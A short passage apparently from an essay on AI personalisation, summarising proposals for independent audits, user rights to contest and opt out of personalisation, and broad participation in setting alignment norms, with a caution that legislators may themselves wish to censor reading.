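Gârbacea also proposes independent audits of personalised systems, and legal rights for users to contest what a system has learned about them and to opt out of personalisation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that everyone affected take part in setting the norms. Either proposal would make users less dependent on a developer's goodwill, but legislators or negotiators would then have to decide what belongs in the personal sphere, and some of them will share Prude's wish to control what other people read.
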